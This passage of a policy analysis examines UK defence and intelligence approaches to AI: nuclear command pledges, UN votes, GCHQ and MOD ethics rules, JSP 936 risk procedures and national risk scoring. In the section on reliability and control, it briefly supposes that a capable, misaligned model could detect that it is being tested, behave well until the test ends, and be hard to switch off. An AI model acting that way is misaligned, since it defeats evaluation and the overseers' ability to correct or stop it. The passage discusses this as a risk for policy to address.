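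Some of the diplomacy took place. According to the UK Government's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), Britain played a prominent part in the first summit on responsible military AI, held in The Hague in February 2023 with representatives from 100 countries. Britain co-hosted the next summit in 2024. Research and expert consultations on accidental escalation were also under way. Much of Britain's closer cooperation, however, was with friendly countries, as in the AI Partnership for Defense, a group of 16 "likeminded" nations.

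Three years after the Strategy, the UK Government was still presenting its main remedies as subjects for discussion. Its 2025 submission to the United Nations, *United Kingdom perspectives on the opportunities and challenges*, recommended that states discuss new communication channels, confidence-building measures and arms control agreements that took account of military AI. The submission improved on the Strategy's description of the danger by adding that operators might trust a system too much, and that opaque software makes an adversary's intentions harder to infer.

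### "No race to the bottom"

The MOD wrote that it wanted to make the most of AI for military operations, but that there must be no "race to the bottom". It defined this as "pursuit of capability without regard for responsibilities and safeguards". The definition is weak because it describes a government that has abandoned safeguards altogether. In an ordinary race to the bottom, each competitor keeps safeguards but relaxes them a little when the others do. Northland, for example, cancelled one set of trials because it thought its rival was ahead, but it did not abandon testing.

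The MOD relied mainly on international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, and on persuading other countries to publish their own approaches. It argued that the law already covers AI because it regulates the effects of weapons, whatever technology they contain. This argument is reasonable for how armed forces use weapons but less helpful for how quickly they develop them, because the law requires states to review new weapons but doesn't specify how long AI systems must be trialled.

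Later in the same passage, the UK Ministry of Defence described its "immediate challenge" as keeping ethical issues, questions of trust and the related policies from impeding its responsible development of AI. A generous reading is that the MOD wanted to settle the ethical questions early so that they wouldn't cause delays later. But it still treated caution as the more urgent problem, and elsewhere in the Strategy it asked its staff to tolerate more risk and adopt AI quickly. It never explained what Britain would do if a rival deployed a less thoroughly tested system first, even though that is when keeping the promise would put Britain at a disadvantage.

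The MOD clearly recognised that haste causes accidents and that Britain was under pressure to hurry, but it discussed the two in different chapters. When it described unacceptable uses of AI in 2022, it mostly had adversaries in mind, because of their "appetite for risk". In its 2025 submission, the UK Government warned that a rush for strategic advantage could lead "countries", not only adversaries, to use AI in unacceptable ways.

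### What "human political control" of nuclear weapons covers

The firmest commitment in section 5.3 is the MOD's promise to maintain "human political control" of British nuclear weapons at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". The MOD also strongly encouraged other nuclear states to make a similar promise.

In a March 2025 draft report for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the UK Government later explained that it ensures political control by allowing only the Prime Minister to authorise the use of British nuclear weapons. The pledge therefore rules out letting a machine decide to launch them. It also seems to rule out a "dead hand", an arrangement that launches automatically if an attack kills a country's leaders. A House of Lords committee heard evidence that giving AI such authority in advance might strengthen deterrence for a time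 but would increase the risk of launching by mistake.

Launching is the last step in the work of nuclear command, control and communications systems. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) lists their other functions, which include following events, planning, supporting decisions and managing forces. The phrase "regardless of any use" does not rule out AI in any of them.

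Suppose a warning system combines satellite and radar data and reports a 95% chance that missiles are on their way. The Prime Minister has ten minutes to decide what to do, and no adviser can explain how the software arrived at the figure. If she orders a launch, the government has kept its pledge because a human politician made the decision, even though she relied almost entirely on the software's estimate.

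Mennesson and Harjani give several reasons to distrust such an estimate. Nuclear command is so sensitive that developers have little data for training AI or checking its accuracy there, and a system that does well in simulations may fail in reality. An enemy could corrupt the training data and leave no sign until a crisis. People under pressure may also rely too heavily on a machine's advice because it seems more objective than a colleague's.

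Specialists whose work Saltini reviewed broadly agreed that machine learning should not be used in nuclear command, even if it becomes technically feasible. Engineers can't fully understand how such systems reach their results, and simpler, rule-based software would be enough for further automation. Some thought AI could have a peripheral role, such as protecting networks from cyber attack. Saltini found little detail in official papers about Britain's plans.

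In August 2022, two months after the Strategy, Britain, the United States and France promised to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. This commitment is broader than the MOD's pledge because "informing" covers warning and advice, which the pledge had left out. It is still loose, because the governments did not say which actions are critical or whether involvement requires more than, for example, an officer reading the software's figure aloud to the Prime Minister.

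British ministers have since repeated the pledge without adding much. In December 2023 the Lords committee on AI in weapon systems recommended that Britain lead efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Two months later, the UK Government replied by restating the pledge and promising to support international dialogue, but neither accepted nor rejected a prohibition. In a February 2025 answer, the defence minister Lord Coaker said that the government does not discuss nuclear command in detail and that research into the risks of AI in "sensitive applications" was under way (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Weapons*, 2025). His colleague Luke Pollard gave much the same reply in the UK Defence Journal's *MoD clarifies AI use in nuclear operations*.

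The government has good reason for secrecy here, because an enemy who knew how the warning system worked could deceive it more easily. Secrecy also means that nobody outside government can tell whether AI already helps to inform British nuclear decisions.

### Other nuclear states, and the votes at the UN

By July 2026, when the Arms Control Association last reviewed its summary, six other nuclear-armed states had endorsed human control in some form.

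| State | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | In 2022 and again in May 2026, promised to keep a human "in the loop" when informing and carrying out the President's decisions |
| France | Joined the August 2022 commitment and cited it again in 2026 |
| China | Agreed with the United States in November 2024 on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Russia | Reported in 2026 that human judgement plays a decisive role, under strict oversight by its leaders |
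| India | Stated in February 2026 that nuclear decisions will remain under human control |
| Pakistan | Supports the principle and urges all nuclear states to endorse it |

The summary does not include Israel or North Korea. Britain had asked for statements like these, but it probably deserves little credit for them. An American commission on AI had recommended in January 2021, well before the Strategy, that leading states affirm that only humans can authorise nuclear use.

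The statements also differ in scope. China's agreement with the United States covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the American, British and French commitment also covers the information used to make that decision. Russia has objected to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they have no clear legal definition. The objection suits a government that dislikes outside limits, but the terms do lack a clear legal definition. The Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or guidelines on AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the main nuclear powers about putting the principle into practice.

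In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including any that use AI, and urges nuclear states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. Britain voted against the resolution, although it isn't binding and its preamble takes note of Britain's own commitment to human control.

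The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Mennesson and Harjani report that Britain, France, the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Russia argued that the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Britain, France and the United States objected at the committee stage that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and repeated their commitment to human control (France's *Explanation of vote*, 2025).

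The resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as checking that states comply with agreements. The three governments apparently wanted recognition that AI might be useful elsewhere, and Mennesson and Harjani think they meant in nuclear command systems. If so, the vote is the best public evidence of how Britain interprets its own pledge. Britain accepts that people must make the decision but wants to remain free to use AI in the systems that support them. The resolution also describes total nuclear disarmament as the only absolute guarantee against nuclear use, which may have put off a government that relies on deterrence.

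Britain does not seem to have been objecting to UN scrutiny of military AI as such. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, names the five countries that voted against a broader resolution on AI in the military domain that autumn. They included the United States and Russia, but not Britain.

Governments had another opportunity at the NPT's review conference in New York in April and May 2026. Britain was then chairing the regular talks among the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises, as the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) noted beforehand. According to Sethi and Samudra (2026), proposals for human control of nuclear command at first had unusually broad support. InDepthNews reported that only Russia had opposed the language in earlier drafts, and that the language was then dropped from the text.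 It would have had little formal effect anyway, because the conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, as the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* records.

On 4 December 2026, at a UN conference, the 75 countries that have committed by treaty to abolishing nuclear weapons called on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control. Britain and the other eight nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026).

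### Is AI a threat or not?

The Strategy's language about danger is inconsistent. In the foreword, the defence secretary complained that people too often discussed AI as a potential threat, but Section 5.3 opens with extreme and existential risks. A few paragraphs later, after describing how AI might speed up a nuclear crisis, the MOD wrote that AI, as an enabling technology, "is not itself a threat".

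These statements can be reconciled by distinguishing risks from threats, although the MOD did not use the two words consistently. In military usage, a threat often means an opponent with both the ability and the intention to do harm, while a risk does not require an opponent. Software has no intentions in that sense. On this reading, the MOD was saying that AI creates risks but only people pose threats, which resembles the distinction that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells drew in American texts. In section 5.3, however, the MOD listed existential risks as part of a broad view of "implications and threats".

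The choice of word matters because the MOD, having decided that AI was not a threat, turned next to adversaries who might exploit it. It promised to maintain deterrence, to consider an attacker's use of AI when deciding how to respond, and to ensure that irresponsible uses were discovered and attributed. These measures assume a culprit whom Britain can identify and deter, as did the Integrated Review's clause on emerging technologies.

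The MOD called its strategy a key element of the National AI Strategy, but dropped that paper's distinction between unsafe AI and people who misuse AI. Saltini found that the official papers as a whole acknowledged the risks of military AI but appeared to give more weight to the advantages it offers over adversaries.

### The researchers who saw the drafts

Different authors may explain some of the inconsistency. A week after the Strategy was published, Whittlestone, Cooke and five colleagues responded in an article, *The UK Defence AI Strategy*. They disclosed that they had commented on parts of earlier drafts and were working with the MOD on reducing the risks of AI in defence. Whittlestone worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Five of the others, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, were at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Markus Anderljung was at the Centre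 for the Governance of AI.

They listed several commitments that they said reflected their recommendations, beginning with the one on extreme and existential risks. Others concerned safety testing, codes of conduct and talks with potential adversaries. The commitment on extreme and existential risks, the most unusual sentence in the Strategy, therefore probably owes something to academics who study threats to humanity. The list does not prove that they wrote it, because government advisers have a reason to see their influence in the result, and the MOD consulted others, including its own panel on AI ethics.

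If the researchers did supply the idea, specialists in extreme risk had access to the MOD before ChatGPT appeared, and officials were willing to publish what they heard. That would support the view that the security papers helped to prepare for 2023. However, a department can include an outsider's suggestion in a strategy without planning to act on it, and section 5.3 has few of the practical arrangements that the MOD made for adopting AI.

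The researchers welcomed the MOD's recognition of extreme risks but wrote that it wasn't clear how the ministry would spot them in practice. They also questioned the emphasis on speed, arguing that using AI to Britain's benefit may sometimes take "strategic patience" rather than the fastest possible deployment. They asked the MOD to set some red lines in advance and to explain when it would decide that the risks of using AI outweighed the benefits. They thought open standards on premature deployment might also make adversaries less likely to field unsafe systems.

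Whittlestone and colleagues recommended the "three lines" model, which private companies use to divide responsibility for risk. One group owns and manages each risk, another oversees that work, and a third checks it independently. The promises in section 5.3 did not provide for even the first group.

Their most specific request was for an advisory panel on extreme risks from AI in defence, and they offered to help. They said the panel should include experts in catastrophic risk and policy foresight, because identifying extreme risks may require different skills from everyday safety work.

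It is unclear whether the MOD ever created this panel. In February 2024, the UK Government told the Lords about a different advisory body, the Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which was set up in 2021. Its members came from defence, universities, industry and civil society, and the ministry's second most senior civil servant chaired it. It had met six times, advised on the Strategy and examined how research projects applied the MOD's ethical principles. Its remit was ethical AI within defence, which could include extreme risks but does not single them out. The government also told the Lords that the MOD would work with the technology department and the new AI Safety Institute to understand threats from frontier AI. The institute had not existed when the researchers made their request.

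## What safety and ethics meant in the defence and intelligence papers

The intelligence agency GCHQ published its paper on the ethics of AI in February 2021, less than three weeks before the Integrated Review. The MOD published its AI strategy and a policy on responsible AI on the same day in June 2022. Both organisations wrote mostly about bias, privacy, reliability and responsibility, and generally assumed that people could correct a system that went wrong.

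### GCHQ's case for using AI

GCHQ's *Pioneering a New National Security* defended four main uses of AI, arguing each time that analysts had more data than they could read. In cyber defence, software would learn to recognise malicious activity and help trace attacks to their source. It would help combat child sexual abuse by searching for grooming in chat rooms and sorting seized images, so that analysts had to look at fewer of them. It would help combat trafficking by mapping criminal networks and following chains of payments, and foreign disinformation by checking facts, detecting faked video and finding groups of automated accounts. The paper described what AI could do in each case but gave no results.

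The agency promised "augmented intelligence", in which software flags information and an analyst decides what to do about it. It did not trust AI to make independent decisions based on predictions about individuals. It made an exception for cyber defence, because a firewall that needed a person's approval would act too late.

GCHQ named four main ethical challenges: fairness, keeping people in charge of decisions, accountability and privacy. Skewed training data had already produced face recognition that failed for large parts of society. Large neural networks are hard to interpret, which is awkward for an agency that must justify intruding on someone's privacy. Systems also get worse with age, since a program trained several years ago to spot malware will miss newer kinds. GCHQ planned a code of practice, training for all staff, a maintenance plan for each system and a way to refer unusual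 uses to senior staff.

The discussion site about:intel welcomed GCHQ's openness but criticised its approach to ethics as vague and not based on human rights. The criticism is only partly fair. GCHQ explained at some length how human rights law limits its work, but its new promises were vague. For example, no outsider could check whether it had kept its promise to "build fairness into everything we do".

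GCHQ discussed general AI only to dismiss it. It was certain that engineers would not build computers that could truly replace humans in the foreseeable future. Its examples of general intelligence were HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Ava in *Ex Machina*, both of which kill people, and it called them "firmly the stuff of science fiction", at least for now. The National AI Strategy cited GCHQ's paper in a footnote but took nearly the opposite view of AGI.

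GCHQ came close to the idea of misaligned AI. It described how a DeepMind program had learned to play video games by trying to raise its score, and explained that such a reward is typically the goal the developer wants. It did not explain what happens when the two differ. Under fairness, it raised the related problem that a system with an unacceptable goal might achieve it and reinforce discrimination in the process. It did not consider what a much more capable system might do with a badly chosen goal.

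### Six challenges and five principles

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) lists six challenges. Algorithmic bias is the risk that skewed data leads to discrimination. Responsibility and accountability may suffer if no commander feels answerable for a system's decisions. Unpredictability is the risk that a system behaves strangely in new surroundings or as it learns. Unintended consequences include side effects on other systems and on how people behave. "People implications" covers changes to jobs as machines take over dull, dirty or dangerous work. The challenge of human control includes working out what kind of human involvement each use requires.

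Unpredictability and unintended consequences are closely related to the danger of accidents and escalation. None of the six concerns is loss of control in the stronger sense. The MOD asked how much control people should exercise, but not whether a very capable system might resist it.

The MOD spent more than 18 months developing its ethical principles with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body. They consulted over 100 experts, including frontline troops, lawyers, engineers and civil society groups, through interviews and workshops, and tested the principles on hypothetical military cases. In 2024 the MOD turned the principles into detailed rules in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, known as JSP 936.

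| Principle | Commitment in 2022 | Example of a rule from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centricity | Assess the effects on everyone involved, including civilians and the targets of attacks | Repeat the assessment for every level of autonomy the system can use |
| Responsibility | Make people clearly responsible for each system and its results | Re-examine who controls the system whenever its use changes |
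| Understanding | Ensure that the relevant people understand the system well enough for their role | Work out how much each group needs to know |
| Bias and harm mitigation | Act early to reduce unexpected bias and harm, including as the system learns | Analyse data, algorithms and models for unwanted bias |
| Reliability | Show that the system is reliable, robust and secure | Set performance targets, and require stronger evidence where failure would be worse |

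The principles leave room for judgement. Under the human-centricity principle, for instance, the MOD gave priority to human life and wellbeing "while taking account of military necessity". It also argued that not using AI might sometimes be unethical, for example when a system would lead to a more ethical result.

The MOD's ethics panel advised on the department's general principles. Its members included an engineer from the arms company BAE Systems and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons. The panel had no power to make decisions and was chaired by the official it advised. It had met three times by June 2022. The MOD disclosed that the panel had played no part in policy on lethal autonomous weapons or AI safety, the two subjects where mistakes were most likely to kill people.

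### The comparison with electricity

The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) wanted its staff to think about AI the way engineers think about electricity, borrowing the computer scientist Andrew Ng's description of AI as "the new electricity". It argued that engineers planning a major system begin with what it should achieve, without first debating whether anything that runs on electricity can be safe. They deal with the hazards as they design, build, use and scrap the system, and change their plans or do more research if necessary. The MOD feared that limits imposed on AI at the start would be "arbitrary, constraining and habitually out-dated", because the technology was changing so fast.

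The argument against banning particular techniques is partly persuasive. A ban could stop the Army from using a technique to predict engine faults, yet miss a dangerous weapon built another way. Engineers also often have to work on an idea to learn whether they can make it safe.

The MOD accepted that there were "important differences" between AI and electricity, but did not name them. One is that the behaviour of electricity is much better understood. Engineers can calculate how much current a cable will carry before it overheats, but they cannot predict what a neural network will do in every new situation. British engineers also set limits on electricity early. In 1882, when electric lighting was still new, they published rules for it to prevent fires.

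The electrical safety rules governed how people installed wiring, not what they powered, so they fit the MOD's preference for managing hazards over banning uses. With some military AI, however, critics object to the purpose itself. If it is wrong for a machine to decide whom to kill, building it more carefully does not solve the problem. Delaying a decision about purpose also makes a project harder to cancel, because the ministry will already have spent years on it. The MOD set one limit in advance by refusing to develop weapons that attack without appropriate human involvement.

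### Risk "as low as reasonably practicable"

The UK Ministry of Defence considered the safety of AI "not a new challenge", because the armed forces already managed dangerous equipment. It relied on its existing safety regime. The Defence Safety Authority, a regulator within the MOD, writes and enforces safety rules and investigates accidents. Named senior people, called duty holders, answer for activities that could kill someone. Where the law exempts the armed forces, MOD policy is to achieve results at least as good as the law would require, so far as practicable. However, in 2022 the Authority had not yet examined how to assure the safety of AI.

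The usual test in that regime is that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). It comes from British safety law. In a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal explained that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The MOD's 2022 policy and JSP 936 do not spell out this test, but both rely on the wider safety rules that use it. Applying it requires at least a rough idea of how often the equipment fails.

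Suppose the Army wants uncrewed supply trucks that steer with a neural network. In trials, the trucks drive for 3,000 hours without hitting anyone. As a statistical rule of thumb, dividing three by the number of accident-free hours gives the highest accident rate still plausible at 95% confidence, which here is one every 1,000 hours. The true rate might also be one in a million hours. Over the 100,000 hours the Army expects the fleet to drive, that range runs from about 100 accidents to a one-in-ten chance of a single accident.

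An extra sensor would cost £5 million for the whole fleet and halve the number of accidents, but the trials cannot show whether it is worth buying. At the higher failure rate, it would prevent 50 accidents at a cost of £100,000 per accident, and the Army should clearly buy it. At the lower rate, it would prevent a twentieth of an accident, which works out at £100 million per accident, and the Army could reasonably refuse.

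More testing would help, but demonstrating a rate of one accident in a million hours would take about three million accident-free hours, or more than 340 years of driving a single truck day and night. Engineers have little evidence about any new machine at first, but they can usually draw on physics and the records of similar parts. With a learning system, earlier test hours count for less once retraining changes the software or the vehicle moves from Salisbury Plain to an Estonian winter.

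Under JSP 936, developers can restrict where, when and for what purpose a system operates, which makes its risks easier to estimate. They can also argue that a system is no riskier than the people or machines it replaces. If they still cannot provide enough assurance, the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) requires that "AI must not be adopted". This is a real limit, but it applies late in the process, and the MOD did not say how much uncertainty would rule a system out.

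### Reliability and control

In these papers, a safe system does what its designers intended, under the conditions they intended it for. JSP 936 calls those conditions the operational design domain. For the supply truck, they might be certain roads, speeds and weather. Developers must test the truck across all of those conditions and show that it behaves safely if it ends up outside them.

This approach is less suited to highly capable AI. A general-purpose model can attempt tasks its makers never considered, so nobody can easily list the conditions it will meet. Testing also relies on a system behaving in much the same way in trials as in use. A truck does, but a capable, misaligned model might detect that it was in a trial and behave well until the trial ended. Thousands of successful tests would then be poor evidence of how it would behave in use.

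Stopping the system may also be harder. The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) requires staff to withdraw an operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until someone at the right level has reviewed it. This is a good rule for most equipment, but it depends on people noticing the behaviour and being able to switch the system off, which researchers most doubt when they discuss loss of control. The MOD also required developers to consider attackers who might corrupt training data or deceive a system, but did not ask them to consider the system itself as a possible opponent.

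These omissions were understandable in 2022, when no military system came close to that level of ability. Monitoring, clear responsibility and the power to halt a system would also help with more capable AI. But the Defence AI Strategy had promised to consider existential risks, and the MOD's safety policy, published the same day, contained no method for doing so.

### Weapons and "context-appropriate human involvement"

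The UK Ministry of Defence did not rule out AI in weapons, but it insisted on "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. A person might supervise the weapon as it operates or control it by setting its limits beforehand. Lawyers would also review every new weapon, as international law requires.

The MOD gave the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound. At that speed, a missile detected 30 kilometres away would reach the ship in less than 20 seconds. The ship may need a system that can open fire faster than any person could react. The MOD argued that insisting on real-time human supervision in that case could be an unnecessary constraint.

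The example is a good argument against requiring a person to approve every shot, but it is also the easiest case. The target is a machine, and there are usually few civilians around a warship at sea. A weapon that searches a town for enemy soldiers has to distinguish them from everyone else, and its operators may have more time to decide. In 2024 the UK Government suggested that a battle at sea might justify more autonomy than a crowded city, but it set no minimum level of human involvement for either.

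The MOD also said that Britain had no "fully autonomous weapon systems" and no intention of developing them. It thought states would struggle to agree on a definition of full or partial autonomy, and preferred to build international agreement on good practice, mainly through a UN group of government experts. Without a definition, nobody outside the MOD could test its statement. If a commander sets a weapon's search area in the morning and the weapon chooses a target that afternoon, the policy leaves unclear whether the commander was involved enough.

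### The Lords committee and the government's reply

In January 2023 the House of Lords set up a committee on AI in weapon systems, at the suggestion of Lord Clement-Jones, who had complained two years earlier about the missing definition. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that gave evidence, reported in *Proceed with caution* (2023) that the committee heard from 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions. The group also observed that the committee's members came from the heart of the political and military establishment. So their criticism is hard to dismiss as hostility to the armed forces.

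The committee published *Proceed with Caution* on 1 December 2023. It supported the use of AI in defence, and thought autonomous weapons might be faster and more accurate and reduce casualties. But it concluded that the government's promise to be "ambitious, safe and responsible" had "not lived up to reality". It also warned that it could be impossible to test such weapons against every situation they might meet. The government replied in February 2024.

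| Recommendation | Reply |
|---|---|
| Define fully and partially autonomous weapons | Refused |
| Agree a new international instrument quickly and prohibit weapons that cannot comply with the law | Existing law is effective; Britain will continue UN talks |
| Show Parliament that legal reviews work for weapons that keep learning | Reviews already recur after major changes, but will need to adapt |
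| Develop standards for testing autonomous weapons | Agreed on rigorous testing; will review existing standards |
| Publish the ethics panel's membership, agendas and minutes | Will publish its membership, minutes and terms of reference |
| Extend the panel's remit to autonomous weapons | Already within its remit |
| Publish annual spending on AI in defence | Very difficult to calculate; will look for better estimates |

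The committee and the government disagreed mainly about how to define a fully autonomous weapon. The committee proposed to call a weapon fully autonomous if, once activated, it could identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention. The government wanted to consider every point at which people had shaped the weapon's behaviour, including its design, testing and orders.

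The government also feared that campaigners would use any official definition of autonomous weapons to start building a treaty ban. A ban might then cover weapons that could act alone but that commanders never allowed to do so. Ministers thought this would be dangerous when Russia was at war in Ukraine and less scrupulous states might ignore the treaty. The fear was reasonable, since a broad definition might include a ship's missile defences. But the government could have written a narrower one, or defined the term for its own policy while opposing a ban. Because it refused to define the term, the claim that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons remained hard to check.

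In its reply on the ethics panel, the government considered autonomous weapons to be within the panel's terms of reference. This is odd in light of the earlier policy, because the MOD had disclosed in 2022 that the panel took no part in making policy on these weapons.

Ministers ended by claiming that "proceed with caution" already described the MOD's approach. Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* thought the government had merely confirmed a course it had already chosen, without engaging with other ethical views. The critics were largely right about weapons policy, where the government conceded very little. It conceded more on openness and on putting its principles into practice.

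### The rules of 2024 and what followed

The government told the Lords that it would publish detailed rules on dependable AI early in 2024, but the published version of those rules, JSP 936, dates from November that year. It applies to everything from targeting software to language models used in personnel work, but not to common office tools when the risk is low. Each part of defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and report annually on whether it is following the ethical principles.

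Staff must rate the ethical risk of each use of AI by its likelihood and impact. Uses rated "critical" or "severe" go to the MOD's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. Those rated "major" go to a defence-wide body, and those rated lower stay within the organisation concerned. AI used in weapons, or in new and contentious ways, receives special attention. These rules are clearer than anything in the 2022 policy, but staff rate the risk on the assumption that safeguards are working as intended. They must also estimate likelihood, which may be little better than guessing, as with the supply truck. If a team's estimate is too low, a dangerous project may not reach the people who would have stopped it.

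The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) kept the thinking behind the electricity comparison. It refused to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because it judged compliance by how a system works, not by what it does. It accepted that some ideas might be impossible to carry out responsibly, but thought it much more likely that careful teams would find a way. The MOD also now said its policy rested on "meaningful human control", a phrase that Article 36 had promoted for years, but it still did not say how much control is enough.

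The MOD admitted in a cover note that JSP 936 was in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the tools staff needed to follow it were unfinished. In the *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024), officials described the senior officers as still "in the foothills" and unsure how to find resources for the work. The second part of JSP 936, which includes a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a training tool made with the MOD's science laboratory. Outsiders therefore cannot see how staff should reach the ratings that determine who approves a project.

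A year later, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) described the ministry's work on responsible AI as "at a formative stage". Seventeen organisations had appointed a senior officer, and more than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The ethics panel had met ten times. The report relies on the organisations' own statements, and the senior officers do not test or certify systems. It is good evidence that the ministry has created the posts, but much weaker evidence that its AI is safer.

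In the summer of 2026, the government published its delayed Defence Investment Plan, Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and Wes Streeting became defence secretary (Drone Wars UK, *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*, 2026). *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) called for stronger safeguards as the new government raised its ambitions. In an October parliamentary answer about Britain's international work on military AI, a minister mentioned UN discussions, cooperation with NATO and "practical risk-reduction measures", but no treaty on autonomous weapons (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026).

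Checking how staff use AI remains difficult even in office work. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported that the MOD leaves individual staff to verify what AI produces. JSP 936 requires documents made with AI to be labelled as such, but its exemption for low-risk office tools may cover much of this work. The lack of central records makes a breach of the rules harder to find, but does not prove that one occurred.

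Iain Overton of Action on Armed Violence, a group that studies the harm weapons do to civilians, has criticised the MOD's secrecy and its dependence on private contractors. Overton (2026) feared in *Britain's military AI revolution* that safeguards were too weak to keep people in control. A month later, he added in *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) that the MOD fails to record civilian harm. This is a serious problem for the MOD's first ethical principle, which requires it to assess how AI affects civilians. Without such records, it cannot show whether AI has made its forces' attacks more or less careful.

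## Risk registers and resilience plans: where catastrophic AI risk could have been assessed

The MOD's safety rules apply once its staff want to build, buy or use a system, so they do not cover a disaster that begins in a private company's laboratory. The Cabinet Office keeps a classified, ranked list of possible national emergencies, from floods to terrorist attacks, called the National Security Risk Assessment. If officials had treated misaligned AI as an ordinary emergency risk in 2021 or 2022, they would have assessed it there.

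### How the government scores a risk

*Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords select committee report on how Britain assesses and plans for emergencies, is the best public account of how the risk assessment worked at the time. Officials repeated the assessment every two years, and the 2019 edition covered about 130 risks. The public version, the National Risk Register, listed 38 risks in its December 2020 edition. The register includes only risks that could do substantial harm at a national level, according to the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* website.

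Each department looked for risks in its own policy area. For each one, it wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which falls between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. Officials then scored the scenario for likelihood and impact, each on a scale from one to five, with each extra point meaning a tenfold increase. Likelihood meant the chance of the event happening within two years. Impact was an average across several categories, such as harm to people, economic damage and disruption to essential services. After scientists, officials and ministers had reviewed the scores, one department took responsibility for preparing for each risk.

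Roger Hargreaves, the official who ran the process, defended the two-year horizon because forecasts become less certain over longer periods. That horizon is sensible for deciding which emergencies to rehearse next, but it works badly for dangers that are new, slow to build or hard to estimate.

Suppose, for example, that a likelihood score of five means a one-in-ten chance within two years, and an impact score of five means at least 10,000 deaths.

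| Risk | Chance in two years | Likelihood score | Deaths if it happens | Impact score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River flood | 1 in 10 | 5 | 100 | 3 | 10 |
| AI catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 10 million | 5 | 100 |

The AI catastrophe has ten times the expected deaths of the flood but scores lower. Each point stands for a factor of ten, so adding a risk's likelihood and impact scores should rank risks roughly by expected deaths. The flood totals eight but the AI catastrophe only six, because the impact scale stops at five. If the scale continued, ten million deaths would score eight for impact, and the AI catastrophe would total nine. The government plotted its scores on a grid and did not add them, but the grid had the same upper limit.

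Suppose the chance is low only because current systems are not capable enough, and engineers expect it to reach one in 100 within eight years. The likelihood score would rise from one to four over a few editions. By the time the score was high, it might be too late to start anything that takes a decade, such as training specialists or negotiating a treaty.

Experts would also disagree on the figures. If one puts the chance at one in 100 and another at one in a million, the first estimate scores four and the second is too low for the scale. An official might compromise on a score of two. But if each expert is equally likely to be right, the overall chance is about one in 200, which is half the higher estimate and 5,000 times the lower one. An official might also leave the risk out because nobody could defend any number.

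The choice of scenario can matter as much as the likelihood. The 2017 register gave pandemic flu and new infectious diseases the same likelihood score, four out of five, but estimated that flu might kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people and a new disease up to 100. Opening a Lords debate in January 2023, Lord Arbuthnot compared that figure of 100 with some 211,000 deaths in the Covid-19 pandemic (Parallel Parliament, 2023). Officials made this mistake although they knew this kind of virus and had held an exercise on a coronavirus outbreak in 2016. Anyone writing a scenario for misaligned AI would have had no past cases to work from.

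### Two separate searches

The Integrated Review made resilience one of its four objectives. In his foreword, Boris Johnson promised a new Situation Centre, which would use data to help the UK Government anticipate crises. The chapter on resilience promised planning for low-probability, catastrophic-impact events, a review of the method for the National Security Risk Assessment, and better tools for understanding complex risks that cross departments. It also promised more people, skills and equipment that could be used in many kinds of emergency.

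These promises could easily have covered AI, but the Review discussed AI in other chapters. The National AI Strategy later left the review of the government's approach to emerging technologies to a planned resilience strategy.

The same separation appeared in how the government was organised. In June 2021 Johnson announced a council of ministers to pursue scientific and technological advantage, supported by a new Office for Science and Technology Strategy. The office was to scan the horizon for emerging technologies, but the House of Lords committee reported that there were no plans for its findings to inform the National Security Risk Assessment. A year later the MOD named the same council and office as its route for explaining AI's strategic effects to the rest of government. Officials may have later connected the horizon scanning to the risk assessment, or shared findings informally. Even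 so, the 2021 arrangement is some of the best evidence for the diversion reading, because the people watching new technology worked for a body meant to pursue advantage and had no set way to warn the people who assessed emergencies.

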